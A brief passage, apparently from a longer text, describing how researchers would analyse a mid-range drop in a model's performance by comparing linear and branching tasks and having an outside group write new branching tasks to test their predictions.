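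If the drop falls in the middle band, the researchers would look at where the failures occurred. For example, the model might do well on linear tasks and badly on branching ones. Each researcher would then write down a prediction about branching tasks, and the outside group would write new branching tasks to test the predictions.
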